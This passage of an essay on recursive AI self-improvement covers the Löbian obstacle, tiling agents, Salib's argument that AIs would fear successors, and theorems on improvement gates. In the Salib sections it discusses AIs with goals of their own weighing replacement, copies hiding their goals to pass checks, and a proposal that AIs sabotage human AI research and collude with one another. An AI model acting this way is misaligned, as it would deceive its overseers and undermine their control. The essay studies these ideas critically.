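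The experiments with Gödel Agent show that a system can improve despite often misjudging its own changes, although they were not a test of this kind. The agent could read and rewrite all its own code, including the code that did the rewriting, while the language model it called, GPT-3.5, stayed the same. Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of the trials, and the program ended unexpectedly in 4%, but only 14% finished with worse performance than at the start.

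In the main experiment, the agent reached 64.2% on MGSM, compared with 28.0% for the standard step-by-step prompting it started from. When a change made things worse, the agent could see its score drop and go back to an earlier version. On the Game of 24, a number puzzle, the agent tried six times to improve its prompts and failed. It then replaced that part of its code with an ordinary search algorithm and solved every puzzle. Since the language model never changed, these trials do not show what happens to self-understanding as the underlying intelligence grows.

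### Self-reference as a source of improvement

Von Neumann became interested in self-reproduction because machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, whereas living things reproduce and evolve into more complex ones. He suggested that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, but that above this size they can build machines more complex than themselves, and the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive". By complexity he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, not the number of its parts.

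Von Neumann's design proves that a machine can build another as complex as itself. If random changes to the blueprint occasionally add something useful, and the machines that have it reproduce more, their descendants can become more complex. The critical size is a conjecture, because von Neumann never defined complexity exactly. Self-reproduction alone is also not enough for complexity to grow. Zhang and colleagues mention much simpler patterns, which computer scientists designed in the 1980s, that reproduce themselves but cannot build anything else.

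The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall applied a similar idea to learning. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) challenges a belief among AI researchers that an endlessly self-improving machine is a "bootstrap fallacy". The belief rested on experience with programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to learning in the desired way but stalled after some progress. Hall also described automatic programming as one of the most poorly developed areas of AI, which is out of date now that language models write working code, including code for agents like the one built by Yin and colleagues.

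Hall argued that all these failures might occur only in systems below a threshold of learning ability. A computer that can carry out a few basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory. Similarly, a system with enough learning ability might be able to go on improving without limit, which Hall called "universality". One objection is that fast learning requires strong built-in assumptions, which prevent a learner from discovering whatever does not fit them. Hall answered that individual scientists do get stuck in this way, but a community can try many different assumptions until some work. Hall's best evidence for universality was also the scientific community, which shows no sign of an upper bound on what it can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form such a community.

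This is a reasonable argument against inferring a permanent limit from early failures, but it does not prove that universality exists. A few centuries of progress are compatible with a limit that science has not yet reached. Science also gets much of its knowledge from experiments, so its success does not show that a mind can improve by examining itself. Hall did not expect a sudden takeoff, because he thought unlimited feedback would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

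Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-improvement only if it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They have proved two theorems about programs that read their own source code, simulate it for a limited time, evaluate the result and output a modified program.

One theorem is that such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program. No part of its code, including a safety rule, is permanently protected, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that any unbreakable rule must be enforced from outside. But the theorem does not imply that the program will improve. In the proof, the program tries every possible text in order and accepts every change, so it can reach worse programs as well as better ones.

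According to the other theorem, a system that can make any chosen edit to its own code, without being given that code from outside, needs a complete description of itself and a mechanism for reading it. The proof assumes that the system writes out its whole successor, so it must be able to reproduce even the parts it leaves unchanged. A program that changes one line of its own file in place does not have to reproduce the rest. A system can also make a useful edit without being able to make every possible edit. The theorem therefore does not establish the conjecture, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees any gain in performance.

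### What language models know about themselves

Language models can already answer some questions about themselves, and Zhang and colleagues review experiments on this ability. It is hard to tell whether a model has special access to its own workings or is drawing on general knowledge of how models behave. Researchers usually test this by having a second model answer the same questions about the first. If both do equally well, the first model's answers aren't evidence of special access.

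Experiments on whether language models can predict themselves better than they can predict other models have had conflicting results. In a 2025 study, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour. On new questions, the first model predicted its own behaviour significantly more accurately than the second did. In the same year, Song and colleagues compared 21 models' judgements of whether sentences were acceptable with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. In another study by Song and colleagues, models could infer their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, but they were just as good at inferring another model's.

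Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found internal features that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it does not. Altering these features changed how often the model made things up. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of its own knowledge, since features that were merely correlated with that knowledge would not have had this effect. But Li and colleagues (2025) found that models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity, and Jack Lindsey (2026) reported that Claude models' ability to detect and control their internal states depended heavily on the prompt and on which layer of the network was involved.

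Zhang and colleagues call all this "quasi-introspection" and conclude there is no evidence that current models have crossed their threshold. That is a fair reading of the studies, but special access matters less for self-improvement than they suggest. Song and colleagues' results imply that one model can learn as much about a similar model as that model can report about itself. An AI could therefore study itself as an outside researcher would, by running tests on a copy, and a weakness found this way would be just as useful as one found by introspection.

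### Partial self-models

A self-model can leave out almost everything and still be useful. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run, and a timing tool shows that it spends 80 of them in one function. Replacing that function with one that is four times as fast reduces the total to 40 seconds. The programmer needs to know where the time goes and what the function must return, but not how the rest of the program works.

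A compressed model leaves out some detail about every part of what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that any agent smaller than its world needs high-level models, which describe tables and chairs rather than atoms. An agent can describe itself in the same way, for example as a system that is good at algebra, poor at geometry and slow when a problem has many steps. This may be enough to decide what to practise. It can also test changes to its training on a much smaller version of itself first, as AI developers routinely do with smaller models.

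Zhang and colleagues warn that improvements based on a simplified self-model may damage something the model leaves out. For example, a faster version of one function might use so much memory that another part of the program fails. Tests of the whole system will catch some of these problems, though not necessarily all.

A rough self-model can be wrong most of the time and still save a lot of work. Suppose one in 100 random changes to a system is an improvement, and testing a change takes an hour. Finding an improvement by testing random changes then takes 100 hours on average. If one in ten of the changes chosen using a self-model is an improvement, the average falls to ten hours.

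## The view that a mind cannot trust a smarter successor

A rough self-model will sometimes lead an AI to make a harmful change, and even a small risk adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, an AI that rewrites itself a billion times will almost certainly corrupt them. If the chance is one in a trillion, the total risk over a billion rewrites is about 0.1%. A proof might establish that the risk per rewrite is that low, but no practical amount of testing could.

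For this assurance, the AI needs general grounds for trusting its successor's reasoning, because a successor whose every action it could predict would have little to add. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an AI relying on proofs has trouble finding such grounds, and called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares study the obstacle in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* using a simple agent design. The agent has a default action for every situation, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, proposes other actions. The suggester may be very clever, but nobody has to trust it, because each suggestion must come with a formal proof that its expected result is at least as good as the default's. A verifier checks the proof in a fixed theory T, such as ZFC, the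 usual axioms of set theory. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

People who believe T can easily see that this design is safe, because if everything T proves is true, the agent never expects less from its action than from the default, however bad the suggester is.

Rewriting itself is just another action that the suggester can propose. Suppose it proposes replacing itself with a faster suggester and leaving the rest of the agent alone. The verifier needs a proof in T that this is at least as good as the default, and the natural proof goes like this:

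1. The value of the rewrite depends on what the new agent will do next.
2. If the new agent always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the old agent's default.
3. The new agent departs from its default only when its verifier has accepted a proof in T that another action is at least as good.
4. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
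5. The new agent therefore always does at least as well as its default, so the rewrite is at least as good as the old agent's default.

Lines 1 and 2 describe the world and the rewrite, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove them. T can prove line 3 by examining the new agent's code. Line 4 is the obstacle, because people simply assume it when they judge the original agent to be safe, but T has to prove it about itself.

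By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. Line 4 is a claim of this kind about every action in every situation. T could therefore prove line 4 only if it already proved that every action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible choice. This is false for any sensible default, so a sound theory cannot prove line 4. The agent has to reject the faster suggester, at least on this argument, although the suggester is plainly an improvement.

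A successor with a stronger theory would be no easier to approve. If T could prove the stronger theory sound, T could prove its own soundness, since every theorem of T is also a theorem of the stronger theory.

### The procrastination paradox

An engineer might try adding line 4 to T as an axiom. The diagonal lemma lets us write a theory that asserts its own soundness, but by Löb's theorem that theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give a small example of how an agent that trusts itself this much can fail.

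The agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in the same situation at the next step. It reasons: "If I don't press it now, then at the next step I will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can leave it for now." The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

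A deadline would prevent this. If the button stops working after 100 steps, the agent at step 100 has to press it. The agent at step 99 can then safely leave it to the next agent, and so can every earlier one. Without a deadline, each agent relies on the next and the button is never pressed.

The paradox exposes a fault in the agent's reasoning that matters even though real machines don't run forever. The agent started from premises that all looked acceptable and reached a false conclusion. An agent that can prove false statements about its successors might also approve a rewrite that destroys it.

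An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the obstacle has to let the agent approve the faster suggester without letting it put off pressing the button forever.

### Towers of theories

One way to do this is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A". Adding the same statements about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 4 for a successor that uses T₆, because the axioms of T₇ include the soundness of T₆. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, since the two theories are different.

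The successor can then approve another that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and it can't justify an eighth in this way. Fallenstein and Soares call this solution unsatisfactory, and it is awkward, but the limit doesn't have to be seven. An agent that starts at level one million can justify a million rewrites. An agent whose theory contains every numbered level could choose the length of the series at its first rewrite. The levels count down, as in Alexander's chains, so the series can be as long as anyone likes but must end.

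The successors lose very little mathematics as their level drops. Mathematicians can do nearly all ordinary mathematics in ZFC, so the agent at level 0 could be far better than the original at designing engines or proving theorems. It lacks only the original's axioms stating that the lower levels are sound.

Fallenstein published another solution in 2013 that allows endless rewrites. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is sound for a restricted class of statements. Statements in this class have the form "for every number n, such-and-such holds", where a computation can check each case. An example is "at every time n, the AI has not yet destroyed the world".

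Trusting a theory about such statements requires less, because it is enough to know that the theory is consistent. If such a statement is false, a computation can find a counterexample. Any theory with basic arithmetic can verify the counterexample, so a theory that also proved the statement would be inconsistent. Each theory in the endless sequences that Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found already proves that the next one is consistent.

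"The button will be pressed at some time" does not have this form. No computation can refute it, because however long the button has gone unpressed, someone might still press it. A consistent theory can wrongly prove such a statement, and agents in Fallenstein's sequence don't assume that their successors are right about it, so the argument for procrastinating fails.

The restriction still allows ordinary choices between plans if later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. After ten steps, the remaining rewards are worth at most 1/1,024 in total. "Plan A is at least as good as plan B" then means that, wherever one stops counting A's rewards and wherever one stops counting B's, A's total so far plus the most its remaining steps could add is at least B's total so far. A computation can check each pair of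 stopping points if the rewards and weights are computable. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent of this kind can justify rewriting itself indefinitely.

This is the most encouraging result about proof-based agents because it removes any fixed limit on the number of rewrites without making the agent's theory inconsistent. However, the agent must be able to state everything it wants from a successor in the restricted form.

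### Acting on the knowledge that a proof exists

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, changes what the agent is allowed to act on. Weaver imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that S proves A, but by Löb's theorem it can't generally conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the proof will pass. If it can show that a proof exists but the proof is too long to write down, it can't perform the action.

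Designers could handle both cases by letting the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A. James Payor used a similar idea in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), where a program proves that safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety directly. Payor pointed out that the idea was 13 years old and expected the solution to be brittle.

Weaver found two situations in which the simple remedy fails. In one, the machine proves "either A is true or S proves A". Either half would permit the action, but the machine may not be able to determine which half holds.

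In the other, the machine needs to know that A(n) is true for every number n, but has proved only that S proves A(n) for every n. S can sometimes prove the second claim but not the first. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". For any n, a finite check will either confirm A(n), in which case S proves it, or find a proof of 0 = 1, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument can be carried out within S, so S proves that every A(n) is provable in S. But "A(n) is true for every n" means that S is consistent, which S cannot prove if it is consistent.

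Weaver's solution adds the term "assertible" to the theory. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The enlarged theory has the principle that if A is true, then A is assertible, but not the reverse. It can therefore prove that all its own theorems are assertible. This avoids proving that they are all true, which Löb's theorem rules out. Weaver also showed that if S is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

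A machine that may act whenever it proves that A is assertible can handle all four situations and also avoids the procrastination paradox. Suppose it leaves the button alone only after proving that "the button gets pressed later" is assertible. If the machine and its surroundings follow computable rules, the quoted statement is a sentence of arithmetic, so it is true by Weaver's theorem.

The solution has two drawbacks. In the enlarged theory, the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence is either true or false, no longer applies to sentences about assertibility. Trust also becomes more indirect with each generation. If a successor proves that A is assertible, its parent can conclude only that "A is assertible" is itself assertible. Weaver's theorem covers any number of these layers, so designers can safely let the machine act on such conclusions, but they have to allow for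 more layers as the chain of successors gets longer.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looked for a solution in the logic of knowledge and belief instead. In the standard logics, which are common in game theory and philosophy, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach showed that if such an agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem applies and the agent "knows" every sentence, true or false. Ahrenbach's two alternative logics drop the second principle, positive introspection, so their agents can know something without knowing that they know it.

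This does not help an agent like the one Fallenstein and Soares describe, because positive introspection is one of that agent's derivability conditions and not an optional assumption.

The new logics also do not solve an older problem, the knower paradox. It resembles the contradiction that Chalmers derived for a reasoner certain of its own consistency, with "know" in place of "believe", but it does not involve positive introspection. It requires only a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence" and an agent that knows that whatever it knows is true. Ahrenbach's agents know this because it is an axiom of their logic. To avoid the contradiction, Ahrenbach would also have to weaken the agent's knowledge of its own axioms or exclude such sentences.

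### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so another approach is to let the agent accept high probability instead. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. It has access to its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not to their exact values. For example, it assigns a probability of exactly one half to the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half". No contradiction arises, because the system's information about that probability leaves open that it is very slightly lower than one half.

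This comes close to the self-trust that a formal theory cannot have, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same way as proof-based agents. Their button example had suggested this, since the faulty reasoning requires trust in a successor but not formal proof.

Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein later developed reflective oracles, which let an agent that reasons with probabilities consider hypotheses about itself and other agents like it. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, explains the drawbacks in *seeking collaborators*, an invitation to join a research project. Reflective oracles assume that a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself, which computers in our universe apparently can't do. This assumption also sidesteps the original problem, because an agent that can look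 up everything its successor will do doesn't need to trust it.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is more realistic. It describes how to assign something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, a gambler who has no time to calculate a distant digit of π might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. Levine (2026) explains the method as a stock market in *Math for AI safety*. Each statement is a share with a daily price, and a slow process reveals which statements are theorems. The prices must be good enough that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

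Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market comes to trust its own later prices, in the sense that its current price for a sentence approaches its current estimate of the later price. This is weaker than the trust line 4 requires, because it involves expecting the later prices to be better informed without assuming they are always right.

Demski uses logical induction to look for "tiling" results. A property tiles if an agent that has it will choose successors that have it too. Demski mentions one limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. In a reply to a reader of the invitation, Demski reported losing interest in the Löbian approach because results about probability seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Demski also thought that maximizing expected value was a better model of how agents act than proving every action safe.

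The work has continued on a small scale. Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier research still working on tiling when writing the invitation. Demski then wrote *Understanding Trust* with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. Its main theorem concerns an agent that uses its initial beliefs to choose its whole policy in advance. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged. The undated paper *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates this theorem.

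One of these assumptions is that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. This makes the theorem less relevant to an intelligence explosion, because an agent like that can't build a successor that is better at reasoning. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken the assumption. It shows that errors in three steps of the argument add up, so if each error is at most 0.01, the agent will expect to gain at most 0.03 by modifying itself. As the agent learns, the average error shrinks towards zero. The proof still assumes some things about the agent's choices, for example that its probabilities in different situations are independent, though the paper explores ways to replace that assumption.

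Demski's *understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known and certain effects. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, which is closer to a real machine's situation. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, Demski now models human and AI progress as two logical inductors and asks when one should trust the other.

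### What the obstacle limits

Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and the researchers who followed them were trying to design an AI that could improve itself reliably, and the obstacle is a gap in the theory of how to do so. Fallenstein and Soares present their solutions as partial and call a fully satisfying one an open problem. They do not claim that the obstacle limits how intelligent a machine can become. Moser and colleagues describe this research as the study of how an agent can reason about its successors without inconsistency or conservatism. The agent that rejects a faster suggester illustrates conservatism, and the one that never presses the button illustrates inconsistency.

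Some later papers state the limit too broadly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor. This is right for a successor that uses the same theory as its parent or a stronger one, but an agent at level 7 of the tower can fully certify a successor at level 6. The paper's own design requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps, which is sensible. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Löb's theorem to AI models that keep growing, and concludes that unrestricted self-verification is impossible at every stage. This is correct, but the models can keep improving at other tasks.

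Fallenstein and Soares admit that pure logic is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world. They defend their model by arguing that a self-improving AI would probably use logic whenever it wanted very high confidence in some property of its successor's code. That seems plausible for a program written line by line. For a successor whose abilities come from billions of trained numbers, even writing down the property to be proved is much harder.

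### Salib's argument about motives

The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a more practical argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts that an AI may be able to build a more capable successor, but argues that it would usually have good reasons not to, because the successor would threaten it in the same way that AIs smarter than humans might threaten humans. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act, so the argument doesn't require machines to have feelings.

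Salib defends three claims:

- An AI that can improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including its own successors.
- Such an AI will probably recognize this danger before it knows how to avoid it.
- AIs that want to avoid self-improvement can probably cooperate to prevent it.

The first claim applies familiar arguments about AI risk to AIs themselves. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, and for most goals it is useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. It is difficult to make a system's goals match its builder's, which researchers call alignment.

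An AI may not find this easier than people do, even if it can give the successor a copy of its own goal. Salib considers an AI that makes paper clips. If only the paper clips it makes itself count toward its goal, then only those the successor makes will count toward the successor's copy. The two will then compete for metal, and the successor will be better at getting it.

The AI could try to avoid this by training the successor with the same reward signal that trained the AI, so that both are rewarded for the same paper clips. But a trained system often learns a goal that merely coincided with reward during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests,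 it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

The paper-clip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal, because that was how it made paper clips. A more capable successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips but fail by the first AI's standard, because it would use up metal that could have been bent. The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that it cannot interpret.

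This is a good argument against assuming that an AI's successor will automatically share its goals. It is weaker against improvements that don't involve training. An AI moved to faster chips, for example, keeps the same trained weights. Salib considers this relatively low-risk, but argues that the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that running much faster could change its priorities. But people already build faster chips, and an AI that does a century of research in a year could be very powerful without any change to its goals.

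### Which ability comes first

Salib's second claim depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. There are six possible orders.

| Order of abilities | What Salib expects |
|---|---|
| Recognize risk, improve, align | No improvement until the AI can align its successors |
| Recognize risk, align, improve | No improvement until the AI has both other abilities |
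| Improve, recognize risk, align | Some improvement, then a pause until the AI can align its successors |
| Improve, align, recognize risk | Improvement without a pause |
| Align, recognize risk, improve | Improvement without a pause, once the AI is able |
| Align, improve, recognize risk | Improvement without a pause, once the AI is able |

Salib thinks the first order is by far the most likely, because AIs should usually acquire easier abilities first. Recognizing the risk requires only a basic understanding that a more capable agent might have different goals. Improving an AI also requires expertise in machine learning. Aligning a capable successor is even harder, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, but few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has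 solved alignment.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Humans and AIs would then work on alignment with similar abilities, and humans would have a chance of solving it first.

Salib also argues that if the dangerous orders were likely, the world would probably be safer, because an AI would usually learn to align successors early only if alignment were easy, and then people should be able to do it too. The inference is reasonable, but what is easy for an AI may not be easy for people. An AI that wants to know whether a successor shares its goals can run thousands of copies of itself to judge the successor's decisions. Human judges are much slower, and they often disagree about what they want.

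An AI could also proceed in small steps, changing a copy of itself slightly, comparing the copy's choices with its own in many situations, and keeping the original in case something went wrong. This would not prove that the copy's goals were the same, and a copy that had learned to hide its goals might pass the comparison. But the AI could solve alignment well enough for its own purposes long before anyone had a general solution, and Salib's pause would then end.

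Salib's evidence from AI systems is also out of date. In 2024 Salib noted that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could readily explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Models have since become much better at this research, and companies can use them for it without asking whether the models would choose to have a successor.

### Whether an AI would have to care

An AI would fear a successor only if it had goals that the successor could frustrate. An AI that only wants to finish its current task loses nothing if a later system wants something else. An AI whose main goal is to do what its developers ask loses nothing by helping to build their next model if they ask it to. Such an AI might not care about its own survival. Salib's argument depends on the AI having lasting goals of its own that it ranks above its instructions. It does not strictly depend on the AI wanting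 to survive, and Salib grants that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that perfectly shared its priorities.

Even an AI with such goals might decide to take the risk. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it soon, so that it will achieve only 10% of what it wants. If a successor of its own design has a 30% chance of sharing its goals and would then achieve nearly everything, building the successor is the better bet. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running obsolete models and treats this as a reason for AIs to hold back human research, but it could equally be a reason for an AI to improve itself quickly.

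Developers can also order an AI to proceed, or retrain it themselves. Salib acknowledges that people might push AI to superhuman levels without help from self-improving AI. In a footnote, Salib adds that people might improve AI using systems that have no awareness of their own situation. Salib calls this a serious danger but sets it aside because such systems would not be self-improving in the relevant sense. This concedes a great deal, because Good's argument requires machines that can design better machines but does not require them to want to.

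### Rivals

An AI that would prefer to wait may still fear that another AI, or another company, will go ahead. People already seem to be in this position, since many who worry about advanced AI keep building it because they expect their competitors to. Salib's third claim is that AIs could escape this position more easily than people could, because there might be only a few AIs capable of self-improvement at first, and they might be able to show one another their code.

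Löb's theorem helps here. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which plays a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever. But let A be the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

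1. If there is a proof of A, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate.
2. So if A is provable, A is true, and the FairBots' theory can prove this by examining their code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves A.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem that prevents an agent from approving a faster suggester thus also allows two agents to rely on each other. In principle, two AIs could use the same method to agree that neither would improve itself. FairBot as described searches for proofs of any length. Andrew Critch showed that a version with a limit on proof length also cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is large enough.

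In practice, nobody can prove much about how a large trained network will behave by examining its weights, and Salib admits that making code comprehensible to another AI may be hard. Levine mentions that each program could instead simulate the other rather than search for proofs. This might work for trained networks, but each AI would need a copy of the other, and competing companies have good reason to keep their models secret. Two copies of the same AI could cooperate more easily, because each could expect the other to reach the same decision.

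Salib suggests that a few AIs might even stop people from improving AI, by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. Salib presents this as a way AIs might save people from building superintelligence. But AIs that could sabotage laboratories without being caught would already be dangerous, and Levine lists this kind of collusion among the hazards of AIs that can read one another's code.

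### Why fear could delay a takeoff

The Löbian obstacle affects only agents that refuse to change without a proof. An AI that accepts good test results as enough reason for a rewrite does not need line 4, so the obstacle would not slow it down. Salib's argument also applies to that AI, because it can be confident that a successor will be more capable and still doubt that the successor will have the same goals. If the successor's goals are wrong, its greater capability makes it more dangerous to the AI.

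If the most capable AIs had lasting goals, controlled their own development and could restrain their rivals, they might pause for years at a level where further improvement was technically easy. This would only delay improvement. Salib expects an AI that has learned to align its successors to improve itself up to whatever the theoretical limit is. Research on how one agent can trust another could therefore shorten the pause, if AIs can use the results before people do.

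## The view that no test can recognise every improvement

An AI that rewrites itself whenever test results are good avoids the Löbian obstacle, but its progress depends on the tests. The sixth position is that every automatic test will sometimes accept a change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is. Moser and colleagues proved this for gates and verified their three main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

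### Soundness and completeness

A gate takes two programs, the current version p and a candidate q, and must halt and either accept or reject q. A score measures how good a program really is, and q is an improvement if it scores higher than p. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

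Moser and colleagues' first theorem is that no gate has both properties. They use a simple score, which is 1 for a program that outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 for every other program, including those that run forever.

The proof constructs a candidate that is an improvement exactly when the gate V rejects it. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on the input 0, and let q be a program that runs V on the pair (p, q) and outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. If V accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, which is better than p, so V is not complete.

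The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as the average reward it earns in a simulated environment, as long as some program scores higher than another.

However, completeness is about program texts, and a gate can reject one text but accept another that does the same thing. If V is sound, it rejects q, but it can still accept a simpler program that also outputs 1 on the input 0. A sound gate can even cover every improvement on this p by accepting exactly those candidates whose text begins with "on the input 0, output 1", whatever instructions follow for other inputs. Anyone with a program that scores 1 can rewrite it in this form without changing its behaviour.

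This trick does not work for harder scores. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it halts on every input. Someone could list the programs that a sound gate accepts, then write a new program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on n, and adds one to the output. The new program also halts on every input, but the gate accepts no program that behaves the same way, because each accepted program gives a different output on at least one input.

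### Searching, chance and secrecy

An AI only needs to find one improvement, not judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues' second theorem is about a searcher that receives p and the code of a program that lists proposals. The searcher must return an improvement from the list if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none.

No searcher can do this for every list. For any searcher, Kleene's theorem gives a list in which the first proposal is a program q and the rest are copies of p. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it does not. If the searcher picks q, q is not an improvement. If it does not, q is the only improvement on the list and the searcher has missed it.

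The theorem does not show that improvements are hard to find. The program p in the proof is known to fail, so a searcher that could write its own proposals would only have to return a program that outputs 1.

The first theorem also rules out a gate that tosses coins and gives the right verdict with a probability of at least two-thirds on every pair of programs. If such a gate existed, a deterministic program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses, which takes 1,024 runs for ten coins, and accept if at least half the runs accept. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible by the theorem.

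Keeping the gate's code secret from outsiders helps a little more, because it makes the candidate that defeats the gate harder to write. That candidate still exists, though, and the proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. If the gate changes as it gains experience, then for each state it can be in, some candidate defeats it.

Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult people, on the grounds that a person is not a computable procedure that always halts. But if Lucas and Penrose are wrong and a computer could in principle reproduce human judgement, then a committee that always votes by a deadline is such a procedure. Some program that simulates the committee would defeat it, though in practice nobody could write that program.

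### Time limits

Moser and colleagues' third theorem restores both guarantees by limiting how long each candidate may run, how many proposals the searcher checks, and how long the listing program may take to produce each proposal. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within the time limit. The searcher runs each candidate for that long and returns the first that scores higher than p.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and there are 50 candidates. The searcher then simulates p and the candidates for at most 51,000 steps in total, and uses some further steps to generate the list of candidates. The self-referential candidate has to run the searcher before it can output anything, so it runs out of time and scores 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it.

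With more time, the same candidate would output 1, so by the original score it is an improvement that the searcher has missed. The time limit restores the guarantees by changing what counts as an improvement, and the searcher is no better than before at determining what programs do in unlimited time.

The limits can change. The theorem holds for any limits that the searcher can calculate before it starts, so an AI with more computing power could give each candidate more time.

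A gate can also score an agent's behaviour in an environment exactly if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, the number of steps is fixed, each step has a time limit, and all rewards and probabilities are computable fractions. But this may take far too long. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories to check, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion per second. Developers therefore have to test a sample and accept some risk of error.

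### A rising test score and a falling true score

A program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its measured score is the number it solves within a time limit. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate that is always right about the measured score can still approve a series of changes that lower the true score. Their construction works for any even number of tasks.

The first version solves all ten tasks but takes too long on each. Every update makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task.

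| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

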